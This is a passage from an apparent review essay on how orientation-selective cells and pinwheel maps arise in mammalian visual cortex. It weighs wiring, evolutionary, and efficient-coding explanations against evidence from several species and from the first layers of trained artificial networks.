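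Schottdorf and colleagues used these measurements to test Ringach's wiring model. Dario Ringach and Se-Bum Paik had shown that the model produces a repeating map if the ON and OFF cells each form a regular hexagonal grid. Two grids with slightly different spacings line up only at long intervals, just as two combs with teeth 10 and 11 units apart line up every 110 units, and this longer interval sets the column spacing. Schottdorf and colleagues calculated that such a map has a density of $2\sqrt{3}$, about 3.46. They then moved the ganglion cells out of their grid positions, but however they varied the disorder, the density did not fall to the observed value. Their most realistic simulation of the retina produced maps that resembled random mixtures of waves, and the density was again too high.

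This counts against the wiring model as an explanation of the map, though the model could still explain why single cells respond best to a particular orientation. Fred Wolf co-authored the 2010 paper, this test and the 2021 review with Schmidt, so one group produced much of the evidence for the rule. However, the value of 3.46 is a mathematical result that anyone can check.

### Did the maps evolve separately?

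Ferrets belong to a different branch of the mammals from galagos and tree shrews, and the two branches separated more than 65 million years ago. Schottdorf and colleagues think the shared design most likely evolved independently in each branch, because the last common ancestor was a small, shrew-like mammal that probably had no columns, and because the circuits differ. Cats have oriented cells in layer 4, the layer of V1 that receives the geniculate fibres, while tree shrews have none there, and their orientation selectivity arises in the connections that follow. Cortical tissue that followed one general rule could have reached the same layout from different starting points.

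The first reason depends on a guess about an extinct animal's cortex. The second is open to an objection already raised about bird and mammal forebrains, that a circuit can change while an inherited structure stays in place.

Meng, Tanaka and Poon (2012), in *Comment on "Universality in the evolution of orientation columns"*, disputed that the density is universal and conjectured that it grows with body and brain size. Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012), in *Response to comment on "universality in the evolution of orientation columns"*, replied that their animals covered a 40-fold range of body sizes and showed no such trend. They added that the salt-and-pepper layout of rodents and rabbits also seems insensitive to size. In their view, size may constrain how visual circuits evolve but does not determine the outcome.

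### Which animals get which layout

If a general growth rule produces the maps, something must explain why rodents and rabbits don't have them. Size is the obvious candidate, because a larger V1 has more room for columns. The measurements don't support it:

| Animal | Area of V1 in mm² | Layout |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse lemur, one of the smallest primates | 48 | pinwheels |
| Tree shrew | 60 | pinwheels |
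| Rabbit | 80 | salt-and-pepper |
| Agouti, a large South American rodent | 320 | salt-and-pepper |
| Macaque | 1,181 | pinwheels |

Ibbotson and Jung (2020), in *Origins of Functional Organization in the Visual Cortex*, already used the grey squirrel against this explanation. Squirrels are active by day and rely heavily on sight, and their V1 resembles that of ferrets in all obvious respects, yet it has no pinwheels. The number of neurons doesn't explain the difference either, because the agouti seems to have at least as many in V1 as some species with maps. The mouse lemur's columns are also larger than expected for its small cortex. Primates seem to need a roughly constant number of neurons for a full set of orientations, so a small primate has fewer sets instead of smaller ones.

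Jang, Song and Paik (2020), in *Retino-Cortical Mapping Ratio Predicts Columnar and Salt-and-Pepper Organization*, proposed that the layout depends on a single factor, the ratio of the size of V1 to that of the retina that supplies it. They draw on the Nyquist theorem, by which recovering a wave takes at least two samples per cycle. If eight cortical cells sample retinal inputs whose orientation turns through 180 degrees, neighbouring cells differ by about 22 degrees and the map is smooth. With only one cell per turn, neighbouring cells sample different turns, and because the retina is irregular, their preferences look unrelated. One growth rule would then produce both layouts, depending only on the ratio. In data from eight species, the ratio separated those with smooth maps from those with salt-and-pepper layouts.

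The agouti and the mouse lemur, which later studies mapped, don't fit. Schmidt and Wolf divided the area of V1 by the area of the retina and got 0.64 for the agouti and 0.4 for the mouse lemur, compared with 0.6 for the tree shrew. These ratios predict pinwheels in the agouti but not in the lemur, when in fact the lemur has them and the agouti doesn't. Area is only a rough measure of how many cortical cells sample each retinal cell, and rodents pack their cortical neurons less densely than primates, so counting cells might explain the agouti. It is harder to see how this could also explain the lemur without changing the predictions for other species. *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain* (2022) uses a related quantity, the number of incoming fibres that sample each part of the visual field. More fibres enlarge the patch of cortex that represents one point of the scene,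 which leaves room to sort cells by orientation. The agouti and the mouse lemur would be a good test of this theory too.

Wiring length provides a reason for having a map. In cats and primates, neurons tend to connect to others with similar preferences, so placing similar neurons close together shortens the connections. This arrangement doesn't shorten them if neurons don't choose partners by orientation, and rodent neurons may be less selective. When the stripes in a test pattern become twice as fine, the preferred orientation of neurons in mice and agoutis shifts by around 30 degrees, while that of cat neurons stays the same. A model that Schmidt and Wolf describe explains this by having each rodent cell receive a random mix of inputs with different orientations. To explain why rodents lack maps, the wiring account therefore has to explain why they connect their neurons differently. If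 the savings were greatest in large brains, the agouti should also have been under more pressure to develop a map than the smaller-brained mouse lemur.

One measurement that does fit is the ratio of central to peripheral ganglion cell density in the retina, which is much higher in animals with pinwheels than in animals without. It is 22 in the mouse lemur and 2.9 in the agouti, and it is higher in ferrets than in squirrels. But rodents and rabbits share a horizontal band of densely packed retinal cells that keeps the ratio low, so a low ratio may only indicate that an animal belongs to that group.

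### What the wallaby changes

Whether a species belongs to the group of rodents and rabbits predicts its layout better than any of these factors except the retinal ratio. Every rodent and rabbit species studied has a salt-and-pepper layout, whatever its size or way of life, and every primate species studied has pinwheels. Schmidt and Wolf therefore suggested that salt-and-pepper may be the original mammalian layout, and that pinwheels appeared in sudden steps when the main lineages separated.

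In *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial*, Jung, Almasi and colleagues (2022) studied the tammar wallaby, a small kangaroo whose lineage split from that of cats, mice and people about 160 million years ago. About 70 per cent of its V1 neurons were tuned to orientation, and its orientation maps had clear pinwheels.

Counting changes on the family tree, as with the camera eye, now favours an ancestor with pinwheels, because a single loss in the ancestor of rodents and rabbits would then explain all the layouts. If the ancestor was salt-and-pepper, pinwheels evolved at least three times, in the lines that led to wallabies, to cats and ferrets, and to primates and tree shrews. Jung and colleagues suggest that rodents and rabbits may have switched off genes for long-range connections in the cortex. If the ancestor had pinwheels, ferrets, galagos and tree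 shrews inherited their maps, and their shared pinwheel density is not evidence of three separate origins.

The count depends on the assumption that gaining a map is about as hard as losing one. If the fourth view is right, a small change in the reach or strength of connections might produce a whole map, and three gains would not be implausible. Barn owls also have periodic orientation maps, in a part of the forebrain called the Wulst, while pigeons have a mixed layout. This difference is hard to explain unless birds can gain or lose such maps too.

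The wallaby's map also differs slightly from the standard one. Its pinwheel density averaged about 2.6 in six animals (range 1.95 to 2.97), and many of its orientation areas formed bands, especially where the map represents the edges of the visual field. Six animals are too few to establish the density firmly, but the average suggests that a density of $\pi$ may not hold for all mammals with pinwheels. Shared inheritance wouldn't explain why the density stayed so constant in ferrets, tree shrews and galagos while their brains changed in size and their circuits diverged. A growth rule that keeps producing the same proportions explains this stability whether the maps evolved once or several times.

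### Artificial networks on a surface

Most artificial networks have no spatial layout to compare with a cortex. Swapping two neurons in an ordinary layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's outputs, so it does not matter which neurons are next to each other. To study maps, researchers have to give the neurons positions.

Researchers can add a penalty for long connections during training. The network then has to reduce both its task errors and this penalty, which favors placing units that often work together side by side. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (Imam, Kielo and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks with such penalties develop smooth maps that match measurements from brains well. Researchers can use these networks to test the wiring-length explanation directly because they choose how strong the penalty is.

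Imam and colleagues instead arranged the features of trained networks on a surface afterwards. They used a self-organising map, a sheet of 25 by 25 units that each hold a list of numbers. For every input, the program finds the unit whose list is closest to the network's response and shifts that unit and its neighbours slightly towards it. Neighbours gradually come to represent similar inputs, if the data allow it. Imam and colleagues scored how smoothly each sheet represented the surface of the sense organ, from 0 for no order to 1 for high order:

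| Signals the network had learned | Order of the map |
|---|---|
| Images | 0.90 |
| Touch | 0.86 |
| Sound | 0.89 |
| Smell | 0.11 |

The procedure pushes neighbours to be alike, which partly explains the order in the first three maps. Its failure with smell is more informative. Unlike neighbouring points in a picture, neighbouring smell receptors in the data did not have similar values, so the sheet had no spatial order to preserve. The smell network also performed much worse when Imam and colleagues restricted it to local connections. Networks that started without built-in locality developed local connections for images, touch and sound, and scattered ones for smell.

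These maps show where on the sense organ an input falls, and they are orderly in both mice and ferrets. The structure of the input can therefore help explain why V1 has a map of the visual field while the smell areas have nothing like it. It doesn't explain why orientation preferences also form pinwheels in some animals but are mixed in others.

### The same features in two arrangements

Squirrels and ferrets both have neurons that detect oriented edges, but only the ferret's are arranged in pinwheels. An animal can therefore have the feature without the layout, and whatever makes the feature common, whether image statistics, a task or a wiring rule, need not produce a particular map. *On the dynamics of cortical development* cites serious doubts that the layout has a function, because species with little sign of it have no apparent visual deficit.

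Two networks can therefore share features even if their physical organisation differs completely, as long as each neuron can reach the inputs it needs. A shared arrangement is weak evidence of shared computation, because a growth rule can produce it as a by-product. Artificial networks don't grow, but they are all trained, and most developers use much the same training procedure. Features that recur because of that procedure would be the closest artificial equivalent of a cortical pattern that recurs because of how tissue grows.

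## Do natural images explain Gabor-like cells?

Image statistics, chance wiring and inheritance could each explain why so many mammals have edge-detecting cells in V1. A sparse code for natural images consists largely of edge detectors, but Ringach's wiring model produces them without any images. Living mammals may also have inherited them from an early mammal.

Natural images could explain Gabor-like cells in two ways. The young cortex may learn its features from the activity that reaches it, in which case changing the input should change the cells. Or natural selection may have fitted the cortex to natural scenes over many generations, in which case the cells could develop in an animal that has never seen anything.

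### Where oriented cells occur

| Animals | Location of the oriented cells | Oldest ancestor that could have passed them on |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, ferret, macaque, mouse, wallaby | V1 | an early mammal |
| Barn owl | Wulst, part of the forebrain | the ancestor of birds and mammals |
| Goldfish, zebrafish, turtle, pigeon, rabbit, mouse, cat, macaque | retina | an early vertebrate |
| Fruit fly | optic lobe | none with an image-forming eye |

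Wallaby V1 cells closely resemble those of cats. Jung and colleagues recorded from 195 wallaby V1 neurons while showing random patterns, to work out which patterns drove each neuron. They found one oriented filter in 43 per cent of the neurons, several in 33 per cent and no preferred orientation in 24 per cent. The same method gave 47, 24 and 29 per cent in cats. In the simplest family tree, oriented cells evolved only once, in a common ancestor of marsupials and other mammals, so the five mammals in the first row count as one case.

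Barn owls could be a second case, but nobody knows whether their last common ancestor with mammals had oriented cells in its forebrain. The dispute about whether birds and mammals inherited their forebrain circuits from that ancestor therefore applies to the owl's cells too.

In many vertebrates, some retinal cells already prefer one orientation. *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates* (Antinucci and Hindges, 2018) lists such cells in eight species. They are usually a minority of the ganglion cells, with estimates of 2 to 11 per cent in rabbits, 10 per cent in zebrafish and 14.5 per cent in mice. In cats, studies found a milder bias in 61 to 70 per cent. Amacrine cells connect retinal cells sideways, and rabbits, mice and zebrafish all have some whose branches extend further in one direction than in the other. This shape can give the cell its preferred orientation. In *Neural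 Mechanisms Generating Orientation Selectivity in the Retina*, Antinucci, Suleyman and colleagues (2016) destroyed a class of these cells in zebrafish larvae, and separately blocked them with drugs. Both experiments showed that the ganglion cells depend on these amacrine cells for their orientation selectivity.

All vertebrates inherited a retina, so its orientation-selective cells may go back to one ancestor. But according to *Preference for concentric orientations in the mouse superior colliculus*, the zebrafish tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, gets some of its orientation selectivity from the retina and generates some locally. Inheriting a single circuit would not explain how one animal produces the same feature in two ways.

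The fruit fly is the best candidate for a separate origin of Gabor-like cells, because its common ancestor with vertebrates probably had no image-forming eyes. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used a map of the connections in the fly's optic lobe, the visual part of its brain, to predict the receptive fields of neurons called Dm3. Their strongest input comes from Tm1 cells, each corresponding to one point in the compound eye's hexagonal grid. For 1,273 Dm3 cells, Seung plotted the points whose Tm1 cells connect to them. The predicted fields were typically about four times as long as wide and fell into three groups, aligned with the three axes of the grid.

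Hubel and Wiesel had proposed much the same arrangement for the cat's simple cells. The fly's three orientations seem to come from the grid of its eye rather than from the edges in its surroundings. But nobody had recorded from Dm3 cells when Seung made the prediction. *The physiological basis for contrast opponency in motion computation in Drosophila* (2021) notes that physiologists have found orientation selectivity in the fly's motion-detecting T5 cells. So flies probably have oriented cells, though it is less certain that they have a counterpart to simple cells.

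### Visual input in auditory cortex

If V1 makes oriented cells because of something specific to V1, another part of the cortex should not make them, even when it receives visual input. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, tested this in ferrets. One day after birth, they cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, the relay for sound, and destroyed the superior colliculus, one of the retina's targets in the midbrain. Fibres from the retina then grew into the auditory thalamus, which kept its usual connections to the auditory cortex, so the auditory cortex received visual signals as the ferrets grew up.

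As adults, the rewired ferrets had cells in the auditory cortex that responded most strongly to particular orientations. Sharma and colleagues compared 42 cells from the primary auditory cortex and 31 from a neighbouring auditory area with 48 cells from V1 of normal ferrets, and found no significant difference in how sharply the cells were tuned. Optical imaging of four rewired ferrets revealed pinwheels, but only 1.1 per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal V1. The areas that responded most strongly to one orientation were larger and less regularly spaced than in normal V1. In two normal ferrets, the same visual patterns produced no response in the auditory cortex.

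The connections within the cortex changed too. Sharma and colleagues injected a dye that travels back along nerve fibres to the cells they come from. Each injection marked about 12 separate patches of cells in normal V1 and about 4 in normal auditory cortex. In the rewired auditory cortex it also marked about 12, though these were larger than those in V1.

Earlier recordings supported the same conclusion. Roe and colleagues (1992), in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, found that the rewired auditory cortex had much the same proportions of simple, complex and non-oriented cells as V1. (A complex cell prefers an orientation but, unlike a simple cell, does not need the edge to be at an exact position.) The similarity is more impressive because most of the retinal fibres that reach the auditory thalamus are of a different class from those that supply V1.

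In a follow-up study, rewired ferrets could tell lights from sounds, and lost much of their ability to detect the lights when researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Detecting a light doesn't require orientation selectivity, however. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function. They think that the auditory and visual cortex have a similar basic architecture and perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

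Oriented cells do not depend on a genetic programme that only V1 has. The experiment does less to distinguish learning from chance wiring. Sharma and colleagues attribute the oriented cells to the pattern of activity in the rerouted fibres, but those fibres also carried signals from ON and OFF cells, which could be enough for chance wiring to produce oriented cells.

### Before the eyes open

Hubel and Wiesel found oriented cells in kittens with no visual experience, and ferrets raised in the dark have nearly normal orientation maps. Animals therefore don't need to see natural scenes to develop edge detectors, which seems to refute the idea that they learn them from natural images.

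Defenders of the natural-image explanation can reply that the retina is active even in the dark. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across it, and over a small area the front of a wave resembles a moving edge. A cortex that followed a sparse-coding rule could learn oriented features from these waves. The features would still be learned, but natural images would have a much smaller role, because the input comes from the animal's own tissue. Restoring that role requires supposing that selection shaped the waves to resemble scenes, or that waves and scenes happen to share whatever the learning rule picks up.

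Some evidence suggests that the pattern of early activity matters. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment in which artificial stimulation of the optic nerve in young ferrets left V1 cells poorly tuned but did not disturb the map. The rewired ferrets showed the reverse, with sharply tuned cells and a disorderly map, so the tuning of cells and their layout seem to have partly separate causes. However, the artificial stimulation began late in development and may have been too crude to show which aspects of the activity are important.

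Experience can also adjust cells after the eyes open. Rearing animals among stripes of one orientation shifts the map, and *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* (Sasaki, Kimura and colleagues, 2015) reports that it also makes tuning sharper than normal. In cats that saw a different orientation with each eye, *Sensory experience modifies feature map relationships in visual cortex* found that pinwheels were less concentrated than usual in the middle of the strips of cortex that favour one eye. All these experiments show that V1 adapts to its input, but they don't show that the input creates oriented cells, because the animals had, or could have had, such cells before the unusual rearing began.

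### Sparse coding against the recordings

Sparse coding predicts particular receptive fields, which researchers can compare with real ones. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* reports that Ringach found important differences between the receptive fields of his macaque cells and the features that independent component analysis learns. The models tend to produce fields with too many stripes, and they miss the broadly tuned, nearly round fields common in macaques.

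The same problem appears in measurements of tuning. Let $R(\theta_k)$ be a cell's response to a grating at orientation $\theta_k$. The circular variance is

$$V = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_k R(\theta_k)\,e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k R(\theta_k)}$$

Each response counts as an arrow whose length is the size of the response and whose direction is twice the grating's angle, since a grating looks the same after half a turn. $V$ is 0 if a cell responds to only one orientation, and 1 if it responds equally to all orientations, because the arrows then cancel. If a cell's responses are 10, 5, 0 and 5 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the two responses of 5 cancel. This leaves an arrow of length 10 out of a total of 20, so $V$ is $1 - 10/20 = 0.5$.

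Macaque V1 cells range fairly evenly from broadly to sharply tuned. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023) trained sparse-coding models with several different penalties on activity, but most units in every model were sharply tuned. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) trained three kinds of network on a million patches of natural images. All three learned Gabor-like filters, but the sparse-coding network was more selective than the other two. Gabor-like filters therefore don't depend on the details of one objective, so finding them in V1 doesn't show which objective the cortex optimizes, if any.

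Efficient coding does better at predicting how many resources each orientation gets. If a code has limited resources, it should distinguish orientations most finely where they are most common:

$$p(\theta) \propto \sqrt{J(\theta)}$$

Here $p(\theta)$ is the frequency of an orientation in natural scenes, and $J(\theta)$, the Fisher information, measures how precisely the responses distinguish it from nearby orientations. Horizontal and vertical edges are more common than slanted ones, in nature and among buildings. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* (2025) compared this distribution with behavioural and neural measurements in people, which show a similar emphasis on horizontal and vertical. In the wallaby, these orientations take up 65 per cent of the central part of the orientation map and 76 per cent of the peripheral part. Hubel and Wiesel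 saw no such preference in their cats.

A more serious objection concerns the size of the benefit. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) measured how much redundancy oriented filters remove. They defined redundancy as the information that the filters' outputs share, which is the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Joint entropy is hard to estimate for image patches, so they scaled each set of filters to give the same joint entropy. The difference in redundancy between two sets then depends only on the entropies of the single outputs, which are easy to estimate.

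Eichhorn and colleagues compared the edge filters that independent component analysis learns with filters chosen at random from those that remove pairwise correlations. The edge filters reduced redundancy by only about 3 per cent more, for both grey and colour images. Earlier studies had put this advantage at about 20 per cent for grey images and more than 100 per cent for colour. When they measured how much information a code needs to reproduce an image patch with a given accuracy, the edge filters did worse than principal component analysis, which removes only pairwise correlations.

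They also fitted a two-parameter formula in which the probability of a patch depends on the overall strength of the filter responses, not on how that strength is divided among them. It described natural images better than the model behind the edge filters, even though the shape of the filters does not affect it. So edge filters may be the best linear filters for Barlow's problem, but almost any decorrelating filters are nearly as good. Such a small advantage does little to explain why evolution or learning would arrive at edge filters. The comparison does not cover codes with many more neurons than inputs, as in V1, or Barlow's later idea that the brain uses redundancy to make guesses.

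Adapting to natural images may have benefits elsewhere too. In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) first identified the feature each cortical neuron responded to, then measured the neuron's sensitivity to it in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive in natural images, while simple cells were not. *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas* (2026) finds neurons in mouse V1 that respond better to natural scenes than to gratings, at every degree of orientation selectivity. These neurons prefer either coarse or fine detail, whereas the neurons that gratings drive best prefer detail in between. Researchers who use gratings to find cells may therefore overestimate how much of V1 consists of Gabor filters.

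Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, offer a different description. They treat each receptive field as a random draw from one distribution, so that irregular fields are as much a part of the model as neat ones. If $x$ is the image and $w$ is a receptive field, the neuron's total input is

$$w^{\mathsf T}x = z^{\mathsf T}\left(\Lambda\Phi^{\mathsf T}x\right)$$

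The columns of $\Phi$ are a fixed set of patterns, $\Lambda$ sets the strength of each, and $z$ is a list of independent random numbers drawn separately for each neuron. In effect, the population applies the same filter to the image for every neuron, keeping useful patterns and damping noise, and each neuron then takes a random mixture of what remains. Receptive fields drawn this way resemble those recorded in mouse and monkey V1. In artificial learning tasks, networks that used these fields and trained only their output weights needed fewer examples and fewer neurons than networks with completely random weights.

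Pandey and colleagues chose the distribution of receptive fields to match the recordings, so their model doesn't explain where it comes from. Chance wiring could be one source. The model does show that a population of neurons can be useful even if no single neuron's receptive field is optimal.

### First layers of trained networks

Artificial networks have no ganglion cells whose positions could set the orientation of a receptive field, so any Gabor filters in their first layers must come from the data, the training or the design of the network. Networks trained on labeled photographs learn these filters, and so do the three networks just described, which were trained without labels.

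In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) tested how little data a network can learn from. They trained AlexNet by three methods that need no labels. One method teaches the network to recognise how far an image has been rotated, and another trains it alongside a second network that generates images. The third, DeepCluster, groups images by the network's own responses and trains the network to predict each image's group. In the most extreme version, they trained the network on more than a million variants of a single photograph, made by cropping, enlarging, rotating and recolouring it.

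To see what each layer had learned, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on that layer's outputs to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
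| DeepCluster, 1.28 million photographs | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| Labels, 1.28 million photographs | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

One photograph was enough to train the first layer, and it trained the second nearly as well as a million unlabelled photographs did. The first-layer filters were Gabor-like edge detectors and blobs of colour, much like those of a network trained with labels. A drawing worked almost as well as a photograph (19.7 per cent in the first layer), although two of the three methods learned less crisp filters from it. Asano and colleagues conclude that early layers contain little information about the statistics of natural images.

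Much of the gain came from the variants. In a test with a smaller network and smaller pictures, an untrained first layer reached 57.8 per cent, and training on exact copies of one image raised this only to 57.9. Training on randomly rescaled crops of the same image raised it to 67.9, slightly more than training with labels on the full collection. The input still has to contain edges, since the network would learn nothing from a picture of a white wall. But almost anything an eye or a camera records contains them, and perhaps retinal waves do too.

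These results support the claim that input statistics determine the first layer, but they also make that claim less useful as a precedent for universality. If a single picture is enough to produce the first-layer filters, two networks can have similar filters without having learned much in common about the world. From the third layer on, the number of pictures and the presence of labels make a large difference. Similarity in the first layer is therefore a poor guide to similarity in the layers where Olah and colleagues hoped to find universal features.

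Similar-looking filters can also differ in quality. Asano and colleagues kept the first two layers that DeepCluster had learned from one photograph and retrained the rest of the network with labels. The network reached 52.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.4 per cent for one trained with labels throughout. Replacing the two layers with hand-designed Gabor-like filters gave 49.2 per cent, and replacing them with random filters gave 42.6 per cent.

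Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches together, would be a good test of whether the network's design matters. A convolutional layer replaces negative totals with zero immediately after taking weighted sums of the pixels, so it matters which filter each neuron has. In a standard vision transformer, the first weighted sums pass into further weighted sums with little more than a rescaling in between, so if the filters were replaced with rotated mixtures of themselves, later weights could almost undo the change. The filters as a group should therefore capture the same patterns as those of a convolutional network, but there is little reason to expect individual filters to be Gabor functions unless something in the training procedure favours them.

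### Separating the explanations

Sharma and colleagues changed the destination of the visual input but not its pattern. A fuller experiment would vary both. Researchers would scramble the activity of the retina from before the eyes open, for example by making ganglion cells fire at independent random times, while leaving the cells in place. They would do this in normal ferrets and in ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex. The explanations then make different predictions about where oriented cells should appear:

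| Explanation | V1, scrambled activity | Auditory cortex, normal activity | Auditory cortex, scrambled activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cortex learns from patterned activity | few | many | few |
| Chance wiring produces the cells | many | many | many |
| V1 has an inherited programme of its own | many | few | few |

The experiment in the middle column has already been done with the rewired ferrets, and the result counts against the last row. Artificial stimulation of the optic nerve was a rough version of the experiment in the first column, and the poor tuning it caused favours learning. An inherited programme shared by the whole sensory cortex would lead to the same predictions as chance wiring. Blocking the ON cells during development could distinguish the two, because Ringach's chance-wiring model predicts that tuning would then fail.

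None of this would test whether natural selection fitted oriented cells to natural scenes, since selection could have worked through any of the three mechanisms. That would take a comparison of species rather than individuals. If the idea is right, animals whose ancestors lived among different scenes should have different cells.

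## Do differences between species follow their surroundings?

Comparing species is a messy way to test whether natural selection fitted visual neurons to natural scenes, because species usually differ in ancestry, body and habits as well as surroundings. Comparing the two halves of a single retina is a cleaner test. The eye inverts the image, so the lower half of a mouse's retina faces the sky and the upper half faces the ground. The two halves share the same genes but receive very different images.

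### Sky and ground

According to *Natural image statistics for mouse vision*, efficient coding models have mostly explained features that many animals share. These models do not explain the finer differences between species, partly because researchers had few recordings of the scenes that other species see.

Gupta, Młynarski and colleagues (2023), in *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields*, used photographs that other researchers had taken for the study of mouse vision, in ultraviolet and green light. In these pictures the light varies more above the horizon than below it, with an abrupt change in between. If the light receptors are equally noisy everywhere, signals from the sky are clearer than signals from the ground. Gupta and colleagues looked for the receptive field $\phi$ of a ganglion cell that minimises

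$$L = \langle |r| \rangle + \lambda \sum_i \phi_i^2\, d_i$$

The cell's response to an image patch is $r$, the sum of the light at each pixel multiplied by the field's value $\phi_i$ there, and the angle brackets average over patches. The squared distance from pixel $i$ to the field's strongest point is $d_i$, so the second term penalizes wide fields. The squares of the $\phi_i$ must add up to 1, because otherwise the best field would be zero everywhere.

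As in Atick's comparison of bright and dim light, a clear signal favours a strong surround and a noisy one favours averaging over a larger area. Here the reasoning applies to different parts of one retina at the same moment:

| Part of the scene | Predicted centre | Predicted surround |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | large | weak |
| Horizon | medium | much stronger in its upper half |
| Sky | small | strong |

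To test this, Gupta and colleagues mapped 31,135 receptive fields in 11 mouse retinas, using a protein that glows when cells are active. All three patterns appeared. The lopsided fields lay in a streak across the retina, and in the six retinas whose orientation they could establish, the streak matched the horizon. When they sorted the cells into ten groups by how their responses changed over time, every group showed the same trends. Recordings from the ends of ganglion cell fibres in three awake mice also showed these trends, although the lopsided fields covered more of the visual field.

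The predictions from the photographs gave the direction of each trend but not its size, so the agreement is qualitative. It is still good evidence for selection, because these laboratory mice were kept indoors and had presumably never seen a horizon from which to learn the pattern. Part of the mechanism may be the pigment that absorbs ultraviolet light, which is concentrated in the lower half of the mouse retina and strengthens signals from the sky. A single inherited gradient in this pigment could adjust many cell types at once. Photographs of the African savanna led to much the same predictions, so the theory predicts that many animals living on open ground should share the feature.

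### Colour above and below

For *Mouse retinal specializations reflect knowledge of natural environment statistics*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) built a camera that records ultraviolet and green light with a 180-degree view. They carried it a few centimetres above the ground near Tübingen, Germany, in places with traces of mice. Except in the brightest scenes, the ultraviolet and green images differed much more above the horizon than below it. Dark spots on a lighter background were also more common above the horizon, especially in ultraviolet.

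They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted code. Some of its filters were colour-opponent, meaning that ultraviolet and green light push their output in opposite directions. These filters were more common when the network was trained on the upper half of the scenes. Real mice have more colour-opponent ganglion cells in the half of the retina that faces the sky, and they can detect colour changes in the upper visual field. But those results were known before Qiu and colleagues published their model, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction tested afterwards. The dark spots are harder to judge. In published recordings of 2,380 ganglion cells, those with large fields responded more often to dark than to light, as would be expected from the footage, but all the cells came from the half of the retina that faces the sky.

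In zebrafish, the arrangement is reversed. Zimmermann and colleagues (2018), in *Zebrafish Differentially Process Color across Visual Space to Match Natural Scenes*, analysed 31 underwater photographs, each covering 180 degrees, from waters in West Bengal where the fish live. They separated colour from brightness and found little colour above the fish, while the horizon and the area below were rich in it. In larval zebrafish, they recorded responses to colour from 4,099 terminals of bipolar cells, which carry signals from the receptors towards the ganglion cells. Colour-opponent circuits mainly covered the horizon and below, and the circuits that view the area above mostly did not signal colour.

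Mice compare colours mainly when they look up, and zebrafish when they look down or ahead. In both cases, they are looking where their surroundings are colourful. A plan inherited by all vertebrates would not produce opposite layouts. This is the best evidence here that input statistics shape features, although it comes from only two species.

A purely statistical account doesn't fully explain either animal, though. Zebrafish also have a very sensitive ultraviolet zone that covers the view ahead, just above the horizon, probably for catching prey. Qiu and colleagues flew a black drone towards their camera at dusk to imitate a bird of prey, and the drone stood out far better in ultraviolet than in green. A mouse that needs to see hawks would benefit from ultraviolet vision of the sky even if the rest of the sky held nothing useful to see.

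Comparisons with other mice also provide limited evidence that the pigment gradient is an adaptation to habitat. The steppe mouse has the same gradient as the house mouse, while two species of the genus *Apodemus*, which live among shrubs where there is less open sky, lack it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that habitat explains the difference. But the steppe mouse and the house mouse are close relatives, as are the two *Apodemus* species, so this may be one evolutionary change rather than four separate adaptations. Gupta and colleagues list other mammals with more of the ultraviolet pigment in the lower retina, including the European mole and the cururo, a Chilean rodent that lives underground, neither of which sees much sky. They may have kept a gradient that was useful to their ancestors, or the gradient may have another function.

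Movement also affects the input. Some mouse ganglion cells prefer a direction of motion that depends on their position in the retina, and *What and Where* (2022) describes how these preferences match the flow of the image when the animal moves forward. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* reports that in marmosets and mice, the gaze shifts typical of each species make ganglion cells fire together. This shared firing partly undoes the removal of redundancy, but it signals that the eye has landed on a spot with strong local contrast.

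### Cell types from natural movies

Efficient coding can also be applied to whole sets of cell types. Two kinds of ganglion cell dominate the primate retina. Midget cells are numerous, have small receptive fields and respond slowly, while parasol cells are fewer, have large fields and respond fast. *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding* (Ocko, Lindsey et al., 2018) derived this division from the statistics of movies. In its model, the cells filter signals from the photoreceptors, and a decoder reconstructs those signals from their output. The best design balances accurate reconstruction against low firing rates.

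The example of two receptors from the discussion of whitening, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, shows why it pays to have two types. Cells of one type all have the same field in different places. With one cell per receptor, the typical size of each response, the square root of its variance, is 1, and the total is 2. If one cell signals the sum and the other the difference, the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, and the total is

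$$\sqrt{1.9} + \sqrt{0.1} \approx 1.38 + 0.32 = 1.70$$

The second pair carries the same information with 15 per cent less firing. The saving assumes that energy use is proportional to the response. If energy use rose with the square of the response, both pairs would use 2 units.

As in still images, the power of a wave in natural movies falls with its spatial frequency $k$, and it also falls with its frequency in time $\omega$:

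$$S(k,\omega) \propto \frac{1}{k^2\omega^2}$$

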